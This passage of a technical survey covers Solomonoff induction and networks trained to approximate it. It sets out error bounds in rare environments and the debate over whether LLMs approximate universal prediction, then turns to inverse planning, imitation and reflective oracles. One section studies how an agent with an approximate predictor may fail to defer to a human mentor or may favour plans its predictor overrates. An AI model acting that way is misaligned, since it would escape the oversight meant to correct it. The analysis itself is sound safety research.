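Suppose we generate each training sequence by picking a source ν with probability w(ν), then drawing a sequence from it. With the coins from the first section, 90% of the sequences come from a fair coin and 10% from a two-headed one.

Out of 10,000 sequences, about 2,125 begin with three heads: 1,125 from the fair coin and 1,000 from the two-headed coin. About 1,560 of these, or 74%, continue with a fourth head. A predictor that matches this frequency gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, although it does not represent coins or weights.

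Log loss rewards a predictor for matching such frequencies. The training sequences follow the Bayesian mixture ξ, in which each source has its weight w(ν), so the expected log loss of a predictor ρ is

expected log loss of ρ = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

Here H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, the loss of a predictor that uses ξ. D(ξ‖ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra loss from using ρ instead. It is zero only if the two agree on every record that can occur in training. If a network is flexible enough and training reaches the minimum, its predictions therefore match those of the weighted vote.

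The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its predictions still adapt to a new source because its input includes the record so far. Li and Teng use this to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. On this view, training makes updating the weights on programs part of the network's ordinary computation.

### Training on random programs

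If the sources are all programs, weighted by the universal prior, the same argument leads to Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this by running random programs on universal Turing machines, with limits on length and running time, and training networks on the outputs. The networks included Transformers, the design behind most large language models, and older recurrent networks. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that a network can learn general prediction strategies from such data.

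Li and Teng describe a plan in which researchers could loosen the limits step by step while enlarging the network and the training set. The predictions would then approach Solomonoff's, as long as training kept finding nearly the best predictor.

A sampler discards every program that fails to print the record, but a network can learn something from every program's output. After training, it needs only one pass through its layers for each prediction. However, a record with a probability of 2⁻³⁰ appears only about once in a billion training sequences. If the record wasn't in the training data, the network's prediction depends on how well it generalises from other records, and the argument about log loss doesn't guarantee that it will generalise well.

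In a 2026 review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this kind of training as learning to compress data. They say it is an open problem what happens when the network can't represent the mixture exactly or when training stops short of the minimum.

Some of the gap between a trained network and the ideal predictor is unavoidable. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example in which the first bit is a fair coin toss and the second repeats it. A network that no longer has the first bit in memory incurs a full bit of loss on the second, however long it trains. Any limit on how much of the record a network can use may cause a similar loss.

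Suwandi also adapts Putnam's diagonal argument. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the actual next bit a probability above 5/8. If this sequence has weight w in the mixture, the predictor's divergence from the mixture over H bits is at least 0.68wH − 1. With w = 2⁻²⁰, this lower bound is about 64 bits after 100 million bits of the record. Any single trained network can therefore stay within a fixed distance of a universal mixture only up to some length.

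### How a small average loss can hide a large error

Li and Teng published theorems in October 2026 on what remains of the ideal's guarantees when a predictor is only close to it. They assume that the predictor's expected log loss is at most η bits above the minimum, so that D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. For an environment with prior weight w, they prove that

total squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first term is close to the ideal's own bound, ln(1/w), and the second is the cost of approximation.

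Suppose η is 0.01 and w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The ideal's total error is then at most about 14. The approximation's bound is about 11,500, almost all of it from the second term, because 0.01 × 2²⁰ is about 10,486.

We divide η by w because η is an average over all training sequences, and only a fraction w of them come from this environment. If all the extra loss fell on those sequences, it could reach η/w bits on each one while the average stayed at η.

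Li and Teng show that errors of this order are possible. Their construction starts with an environment that prints one fixed sequence, whose beginning y is so unusual that the mixture gives it a probability of only about 2⁻²⁰. We can build a bad predictor that copies the ideal except on the 10,485 bits after y, where it gives each outcome a probability of one half.

Replacing a prediction with a coin toss adds at most one bit to the expected loss. Only about one training sequence in a million begins with y, so replacing 10,485 predictions in those sequences adds at most 10,485 × 2⁻²⁰ bits to the average loss, which is just under 0.01 bits. But in the environment that always prints y, the predictor makes all 10,485 coin-toss predictions. Each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of more than 5,200.

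For the universal mixture, Li and Teng need strings whose probability is close to the weight of the environment that prints them. Each string consists of m ones, a zero, and then m bits chosen so that the whole string has no description shorter than m bits. Its environment prints the string followed by endless zeros.

The opening run of ones shows how long the string will be, so no such string is the beginning of another. The coding theorem for finite objects therefore applies, and the gap that Gács found for growing sequences doesn't arise. Li and Teng conclude that, for any positive η, the error can reach the order of η × 2^(K(μ)) in infinitely many computable environments.

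They used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they report having checked and revised. The basic construction is short enough to verify by hand, as above. It shows that a bad predictor can have a low average loss, but a person designed that predictor, so it doesn't show that training produces one.

### Why the average stays low

The approximation's extra squared error, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 for η = 0.01.

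The proof relies on the vote being an average of the environments' predictions. Suppose two environments are equally likely given the record, and one gives a probability of 0.2 that the next bit is 1 while the other gives 0.8. The vote gives 0.5, which is off by 0.3 whichever environment is the true one, so its average squared error is 0.09. A predictor that gives 0.6 is off by 0.4 in one case and 0.2 in the other, so its average squared error is 0.10. The difference, 0.01, is the square of the distance between 0.6 and the vote.

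The same identity holds at every step, so the average extra error depends only on how far the predictor is from the vote. The bad predictor's error of 5,200 is consistent with this result, because it occurs in an environment with weight 2⁻²⁰ and so adds only about 0.005 to the average. We could not have found the average by adding up the separate bounds, because each environment's bound η/w, multiplied by its weight w, contributes η, and the sum over infinitely many environments is infinite.

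Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models score well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but still do badly in rare settings. They offer no measurements to test it.

Users often care about a particular group of tasks rather than the whole prior. Suppose the group makes up a thousandth of the training sequences and η is again 0.01. Li and Teng's bound on the average extra error within the group, compared with a vote over that group alone, is then about 28. If developers raise the group's share to a tenth and again train to within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, the bound falls to about 3. This supports adding real or synthetic examples of important but rare tasks. It also supports mixing old data into later training, since the bound gives no guarantee for a task whose share falls to zero.

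The choice of universal machine also matters, because a network might train on programs for one machine and then face environments drawn from another machine's prior. If the translators between the machines are 10 bits long, the environments' relative weights can differ by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the η term in the bound can grow by the same factor.

Another remedy is to square each sequence's log loss before averaging, so that a few very badly predicted sequences raise the training loss much more. Li and Teng prove that the approximation term then grows with the square root of η/w, which would reduce 10,486 to about 102, up to a constant. The comparison is rough, because η now measures a gap in squared loss, and the bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

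Real training uses a finite sample, which may miss some events. Suppose a predictor for a fair coin must either rule out heads or give heads a probability of 1/4. If ten training tosses all come up tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance, ruling out heads fits the sample better but gives infinite expected log loss on new tosses. Any finite sample could be all tails, so the expected divergence is infinite for every sample size. Li and Teng avoid this by using squared error, which stays finite. The error from limited data then shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, though the rate depends on the mixture and the sequence length.

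### When the predictor guides an agent

An agent's actions help determine which predictions it needs. Suwandi therefore considers two policies, one that collected the training data and one that the agent follows afterwards. κ is the largest factor by which the second policy makes any combination of history and action more likely than it was in training. If the agent always takes an action that the training policy took 1% of the time, κ is 100.

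A rare environment and a rarely tried action can multiply each other's effect on a predictor's total error. Suwandi extends Li and Teng's construction by having the agent and the training policy take the same action until an unusual string appears. The agent then switches permanently to a second action, while the training policy switches in only 1% of cases. The predictor's useless guesses come after both the string and the switch. The switch makes them a hundred times rarer in training, so there can be a hundred times as many of them. With η = 0.01 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the total error can be of the order of a million. Requiring the predictor to be computable doesn't remove this penalty, because the bad predictor for any one such environment can be computable.

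The penalties don't always multiply. For a particular prediction, Suwandi finds that the factor is

(how much more often the agent reaches this point than the training policy) × (the environment's current weight / its starting weight)

If nothing in the history distinguishes the rare environment from the others, its weight hasn't changed and the second factor is 1. Training sequences from all the other environments then contain the same history, so an error after that history would raise the average loss. If the history has identified the rare environment with certainty, the second factor is 1/w and the agent may lose as much as the full product.

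Planning adds a further risk, because an agent that maximises predicted reward favours plans that its predictor overrates. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses between two actions twenty times and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. One sequence has an expected reward of 1/4, and the rest have 1/2. The predictor is right about every sequence except the bad one, which it values at 3/4. A training policy that chose at random would follow the bad sequence about once in a million tries, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the predictor's loss. The planner still chooses the bad sequence every time.

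Suwandi also bounds how much expected reward such a planner can lose. If the total reward is between 0 and 1 and κ covers both the chosen plan and the best one, the loss under the mixture is at most √(1.39 × κη). For κ = 100 and η = 0.0001, this is about 0.12. For the same κ and η = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1, which is uninformative because the loss can never be more than 1.

If training never included an action, κ is infinite for any policy that takes it. Suppose the training policy always took a safe action with an expected reward of 0.5. The predictor may estimate that reward perfectly and still estimate 0.1 for another action whose true expected reward is 0.9. The agent then keeps taking the safe action and loses 0.4 in expected reward, although η is zero. A policy that only occasionally enters situations training never covered is less of a problem, because Suwandi's bound then adds only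 the probability of entering them.

Some proposals for safer agents depend on an ideal predictor's estimates. In *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (2026), Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen describe an agent that hands control to a mentor when the best value it expects falls below a threshold. An agent with an approximate predictor may misjudge when to do this, especially after an unusual history. If the history had probability p in training, the divergence from that point on can be as large as η/p, which is 100 bits for η = 0.01 and p = 1/10,000. Suwandi shows that if a designer can bound the resulting error in value, raising the threshold by that bound ensures that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would.

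Even if both agents defer at the same times, their other actions can differ. Suppose two environments are equally likely and each rewards a different action. The ideal agent is indifferent, so it follows a fixed tie-breaking rule and takes the first action. A tiny error in the learned predictor makes the second action look better, so the other agent takes that one. Neither agent defers, but in the environment that rewards the first action, the ideal agent always succeeds and the other always fails.

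### Large language models

Language models also learn by minimising log loss, and several researchers have linked them to Solomonoff induction. Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock explore the hypothesis in *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) that minimising the loss approximates Solomonoff's prior. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim reject the link in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026).

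Their main argument uses the same formula as the argument for learning the vote. Expected log loss is the entropy of the training distribution plus the predictor's divergence from it, so training pushes the predictor towards whatever distribution the developers supply. The formula contains no preference for short programs. More computing power brings the predictor closer to that distribution but doesn't change the distribution itself. In Grau-Moya's experiment, the preference for short programs came from the process that generated the data.

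Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn some limited form of Solomonoff's method, but they deny that low log loss implies it has done so. A well-trained language model approaches the distribution of its training text, which we can regard as a mixture of many sources. But the weights in that mixture depend on what people write and which texts developers keep, and it is a conjecture that they resemble the universal prior.

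Wan and Mei try to connect the two by building programs from a trained model. Each program for a text x contains a code for x based on the model's predictions, a random seed, and instructions for decoding. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the code and the greater the programs' total weight. These are valid programs for a universal machine, so their total weight cannot exceed M(x).

Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but point out that a rising lower bound may remain far below its target. For example, if M(x) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a better model raises the programs' weight from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, that weight is still a negligible share of M(x). In a later version of their paper, Wan and Mei assume that the bound and its target are approximately equal before drawing conclusions about next-token prediction. The link between a language model and Solomonoff's prediction depends on that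 assumption.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on continuing sequences of digits drawn from a class of about 178,000 programs. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which only counts how often each symbol has appeared. By domination, any mixture that gives this estimator a weight of 0.1 loses at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, more than the estimator does.

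None of the models stayed within this limit. After 24 digits, the best had lost 4.5 bits more than the estimator, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. The worst model would have done better by guessing digits at random, which loses about 80 bits in total. Over 256 digits, the extra loss levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits for the three best models and kept growing for the others.

The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight of 0.1. We would expect an extra loss of 7 to 13 bits from a mixture that gave the estimator a weight between 1/128 and 1/8192, and Solomonoff's vote might give it less than 0.1. The models that kept falling behind are stronger evidence, because a mixture's extra loss can't grow without limit. However, 256 digits are too few to show that theirs would.

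The results count against the claim that these models are nearly universal predictors, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that the models approximate a vote over the sources of their training data. Digits from small random programs are probably rare in that data, and Li and Teng's theorem allows large errors in rare environments. Zenil and colleagues partly exempt newer systems from leading developers, naming Fable and Astra, which they say combine language models with symbolic methods.

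### Simplicity bias

Networks may be biased towards simple patterns even if the loss function isn't. A network with randomly set parameters computes simple functions far more often than complicated ones, much as a universal machine with random input prints simple sequences more often. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) argue that this bias offsets the much larger number of complicated functions, which would help explain why networks with more parameters than training examples can still generalise. Sterkenburg lists their work among recent attempts to connect deep learning with Solomonoff induction.

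Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers often estimate simplicity with a compression program. Zenil and colleagues object that ordinary compressors mainly detect repetition and uneven frequencies. Such a compressor cannot shorten the digits of π, for example, although a short program can print them all. Evidence that networks are biased toward compressible patterns is therefore only weak evidence of a bias toward patterns with short programs.

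In one experiment by Zenil and colleagues, context tree weighting predicted the next bit much better than a Transformer but was no better at extrapolating beyond the range of the training data or at recovering the rule that produced those data. They propose testing predictors on sequences that compress equally well but have generating programs of different lengths.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures simplicity without compressors or programs. It applies to Bayesian models with continuous parameters. Given n independent observations, such a model assigns the data a probability Zₙ, averaged over all parameter values in proportion to the prior. For large n,

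−ln Zₙ ≈ (loss of the best parameters) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

Here λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. In a regular model, where different parameters give different predictions, λ is half the number of parameters and m is 1. A coin has one parameter, so this agrees with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator's extra loss of about ½ log₂ n bits.

In neural networks, many parameter settings can give the same predictions, so λ may be much smaller. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ab, where a and b are unknown numbers between −1/2 and 1/2. If the coin is fair, every pair in which a or b is zero fits perfectly. With a uniform prior, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Ignoring constants, the penalty after a million tosses is about 4.3, compared with 13.8 for a regular model with two parameters.

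In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) show that Solomonoff's vote also benefits from a small λ. They construct a program that uses random bits to pick a region of the parameter space with its prior probability. The program samples each observation from the model at the centre of the region and prints it. As the record grows, the program picks smaller and smaller regions within that region.

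The regions shrink fast enough that using their centres changes the logarithm of the probability by at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or π²/6. At every length, the program therefore gives the data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of Zₙ. Because M dominates every such program, −ln M exceeds −ln Zₙ by at most a constant, which depends mainly on the length of the model's description. The same program has to work for every n, or the constant could grow with n.

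The result gives only an upper bound on the vote's loss, and the vote may do much better by using a different program. The result also assumes that the model is computable and never gives an observation a probability near zero. Troiani and Murfet prove it for Bayesian averages over parameters, while ordinary training ends with a single setting of them. Extending the result to trained networks would require a proof that this setting's predictions are close to those of the average.

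## When the behaviour to be predicted is another agent's

The process that produced a record may be a person or a machine that chooses its actions, and the ideal predicts it in the same way as any other process. We keep every program that would have acted as the agent did, given what the agent observed, and weigh those programs' predictions of its next action. Each program takes the agent's observations as input and outputs the agent's actions, whereas the programs in AIXI's hypotheses take actions and output observations.

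Domination still applies, so if a 1,000-bit program describes how a person behaves, the total log loss of the programs' weighted vote exceeds that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, however long we watch her. The programs need not refer to what she wants or believes, but people usually predict one another by considering wants and beliefs. Program length helps explain why this works.

### Goals as short descriptions

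Suppose a robot moves around a floor of 100 cells and always takes the shortest route to its charger. A program that lists a direction for every cell needs 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits. A program that plans routes might need 60 bits for a general planner and 7 for the charger's location, so it starts with 2¹³³ times as much weight as the list. If someone moves a wall, the planner also predicts the new route, which the list gets wrong. If the robot's map is out of date, we can give the planner the old map and predict that the robot will head for a blocked door.

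Many programs that fit the robot's record share this planner and goal but differ in how they break ties or how often they make mistakes. "It wants to reach the charger" summarises what they have in common. The rational-agent model is useful when such a summary is much shorter than a direct description of the behaviour.

In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used this model to infer goals from actions, a method they call inverse planning. They assumed that an agent plans approximately rationally, then applied Bayes' rule to its possible goals. They compared the method's inferences with people's judgements about figures moving through simple mazes.

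For example, a woman is on a street with a café at the east end and a library at the west end. At first we think both destinations are equally likely, and we expect each of her steps to be toward her destination with probability 0.9. After two steps east, the odds are 81 to 1 for the café. She then takes three steps west, and the odds become 9 to 1 for the library.

Neither fixed goal explains all five steps well. Their probability is 0.1² × 0.9³, or about 0.007, if the goal was always the library, and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if the agent changed its mind after the second step. Even if we started with only a 1% probability of that change of mind, it is now the best explanation. Baker and colleagues found that people often switch goals midway.

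### Agents and devices

Inverse planning assumes that the system has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests that assumption too. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description of what it does.

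Orseau and colleagues form one weighted vote over devices, which map inputs directly to outputs, and another over agents, which pursue goals. If the two start with equal weight, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent vote and the device vote give to the behaviour.

They tested the formula on a triangle that they steered through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional errors. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a higher probability, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

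| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the model allows agents to switch goals. If it didn't, the agent score would be 92.1 and the device explanation would score better. For the random moves, the odds are about 12 to 1 in favour of a device, but neither explanation predicts the moves well, since guessing all four directions equally often would score 138.6.

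These verdicts depend on which goals and devices the lists include. A triangle that runs in circles would look like an agent if "run in circles" were a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this and say that their definition of agency is relative to the observer.

Replacing the lists with all programs creates a different problem. The universal prior for devices includes a program that contains a planner, so it can describe any agent as a device by adding only the planner's fixed length to the description. A speed prior penalises such descriptions further by counting the time the planner takes to run. But if planning time isn't counted for the agent hypotheses, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising the length of the goal twice.

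### Which part is the goal and which is the error

A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win but playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the player's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to tell which explanation is right in such cases.

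We can describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair fits if p(R) reproduces what the person does. Any reward function fits any person when paired with a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and produce the person's behaviour directly.

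We might hope that the simplest pair is the right one. But three trivial pairs always fit:

- The planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

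All three trivial pairs are nearly as simple as possible. A short program can recover the behaviour from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each trivial pair adds only a few instructions to a program for the behaviour. If the behaviour has a complexity of a million bits, and the short program and the added instructions each take at most 100 bits, each trivial pair is within about 200 bits of the simplest pair.

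If "wants to win, but plays badly in these ways" fits the chess player, so does "wants to lose, but plans as if every reward had the opposite sign". Reversing both the goal and the planning method also adds only a few instructions, so the universal prior gives the two descriptions similar weights.

The argument holds only in a programming language where these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much longer than the trivial ones. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and change their minds when someone argues with them.

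This ambiguity doesn't make the person harder to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and every pair of planner and reward function that fits her behaviour gives those same actions. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to help her. A coach who wrongly believes that the losing player wants to lose will give him the opposite of the advice he needs. For any policy a helper might choose, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the helper's regret at least half the maximum possible.

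Baker and colleagues get definite answers because they assume approximately rational planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and conclude that people must share some of them because they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. No one can learn these assumptions from observation alone, however long it continues.

### Imitation

A learner that only needs to imitate a demonstrator can ignore goals, predict what the demonstrator would do next, and do that. But its predictions then affect what happens. One early mistake may lead to a situation the demonstrator would never have entered, where the learner has no examples to follow. If the environment restarts regularly, such mistakes can't accumulate for long.

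Michael Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda removed the restarts in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their learner keeps the models of the demonstrator that have the most weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator to act the rest of the time. If one model assigns two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.7 and 0.3, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining 0.2. Cohen and colleagues present their error bounds as the first finite ones for an agent in general environments, since earlier results covered only behaviour in the limit. They note that imitation is easier than maximising reward.

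In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) proposes imitation as the basis of purposeful behaviour. People learn to apologise, take turns or merge into traffic largely by picking up patterns from others, without a reward for each step. In his theory, each hypothesis is a program that generates whole interactions, including the actions. To act, the agent draws one program at random, with probability proportional to the program's current weight, and does what that program would do.

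The programs' weights change by a special rule:

new weight of p ∝ starting weight of p × the probabilities that p gave to the observations, given the actions

The probabilities that p gave to the agent's own actions don't count towards p's weight. Suppose two programs have equal weight. In one, the mushrooms in a wood are safe and people eat them, while in the other they are poisonous and people leave them alone. The agent happens to draw the first program and eats a mushroom. If it then updated on its own action, it would rule out the second program and become certain that mushrooms are safe. Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay equal until the agent sees whether it falls ill. If it instead watches someone else eat a mushroom, that action is an observation and counts as evidence.

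Ortega proves a guarantee for settings where the world sometimes shows the correct next action and sometimes leaves the agent to produce it. If the correct actions follow a computable rule, the total divergence between the agent's behaviour and that rule is finite, so the agent makes only finitely many large errors. "Correct" means what the world would have produced in the agent's place, so an agent that imitates a mediocre chess player learns to play mediocre chess. Researchers often infer goals instead of copying behaviour because they want a machine that does better than its teachers. Ortega answers that maximising reward is itself a computable pattern the agent can learn, so rewards become one sort of information among others.

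### When both sides predict

If the other agent also predicts the observer and acts on that prediction, each one's best action depends on the other's reasoning. Two programs that try to choose their actions by simulating each other never finish, because each simulation contains another.

Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how players might reach one by learning. In their setting, players repeat a game indefinitely, know their own payoffs and see one another's moves. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the strategies the other players use. If every player's prior does so, the players learn to predict one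 another, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The agent's list of hypotheses must still include the source of its observations, but this condition is harder to meet when the source is another agent reasoning from its own list. We need a set of strategies that also includes the best responses to priors over that set.

Some small sets have this property. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in a round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. One such set contains, for each t, the strategy "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", plus a strategy that never defects first. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the set defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player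 only has to decide when to defect first. The best response to any prior over the set is therefore in the set.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding one more strategy can spoil this. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected against it may do well to cooperate again to restore mutual cooperation, and no strategy in the original set does that. We could add this response to the set, but then the priors would cover more strategies and the best responses might change.

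Two players who each consider every computable strategy still leave the other's strategy out of their hypotheses. Each plays a best response to a universal mixture, and that response is incomputable for the same reason that AIXI is.

John Nachbar showed in papers published in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty arises in a large class of repeated games. In these games, no beliefs satisfy all three of the following conditions: the players learn to predict each other whenever each uses a strategy that the other thought possible; the strategies they think possible are sufficiently varied; and those strategies include a best response to each player's own beliefs.

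Matching pennies is a simple example of the conflict. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both use deterministic strategies and care only about the next round. If each learned to predict the other with near certainty, the first would always choose the matching side and the second the opposite side. The coins can't both match and differ, so at least one player must fail to learn to predict the other.

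### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to its own members. Every strategy in it is a program that can toss coins and consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can ask the oracle whether some program T outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

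T may itself consult the oracle, which could create a paradox. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, for which the rules allow a random answer. No other probability of answering yes is consistent.

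Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently. If a program may never output anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or the other, so every strategy's probabilities sum to 1. A program can estimate any of these probabilities by repeatedly halving the range of p. Ten questions are enough to get within about a thousandth. This makes it possible to build a mixture that dominates all the strategies and is itself one of them.

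The oracle also solves the problem of ties. Suppose actions A and B have expected values V(A) and V(B) between 0 and 1. The player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (V(A) − V(B) + 1)

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the player takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is fine. A best response to the mixture is therefore a program in the set, so each player's prior gives the others positive weight. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, this works for every lower semicomputable prior over the set.

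Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure answers more and more questions with finer and finer rounding, and backtracks whenever its answers are inconsistent. An ordinary computer can therefore approximate the players. The oracle can't solve the halting problem, because its random answers hide too much information.

The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know the game's rules and learn by Thompson sampling. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also extend the oracle to more than two actions. They show that in a known game, ordinary Bayesian players with priors over the whole set eventually play almost as they would in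 a near-equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. If the game is unknown but computable, the probability that a Thompson sampler's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1.

In matching pennies, the equilibrium requires both players to behave unpredictably. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the set may not contain those deterministic responses. The best responses it does contain can get their randomness from how the oracle breaks ties.

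All the players have to use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can resolve ties and unfinished programs differently, so sharing one partly coordinates the players' beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their result makes equilibrium natural only to the extent that a shared oracle is natural.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI forms beliefs about everything except itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game's world but is not in it. A real agent is part of the world, and other parts may predict, copy or resemble it.

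*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe that contains the agent. A universe is simpler to describe when its agents are similar. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. The universal prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which other agents resemble the agent, so its own choices become evidence about theirs.

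The effect on behaviour is clearest when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to its copy making the same choice, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting. The agent cooperates whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7.

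This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. The agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's, and defecting scores 1 or 2 points more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so a causal reasoner defects.

Ortega's rule forbids an agent from using its own actions as evidence in this way. The rule is clearly right in the mushroom example, because the agent chose by a random draw that had nothing to do with the mushrooms. In the dilemma, the same program produces both choices, so each choice is evidence about the other. The two theories differ over whether an agent should use that evidence when it decides.

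The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, and proves that the agents approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. There, each agent's policy is close to the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about how similar the agents are. The paper defines a separate equilibrium for agents whose beliefs about these similarities are correct, but it proves convergence only to the subjective one.

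Without such an oracle, predicting actions and observations together can interfere with learning about the world. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's vote to the whole sequence of actions and observations. A program then gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts the observations less well than other programs do.

Suppose every observation copies the agent's last action, and the agent always chooses 1. Under one hypothesis, the actions are fair coin tosses and observations always copy them, so each action-observation pair has probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Under another, the action is 1 with probability 0.95 and observations copy it only 60% of the time, so each pair has probability 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. After 100 steps, the probability of the second hypothesis relative to the first has grown by a factor of nearly 500,000, although the second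 is wrong about how observations depend on actions. AIXI takes the actions as given and compares only the probabilities of the observations, 1 and 0.6, so it quickly favours the first hypothesis.

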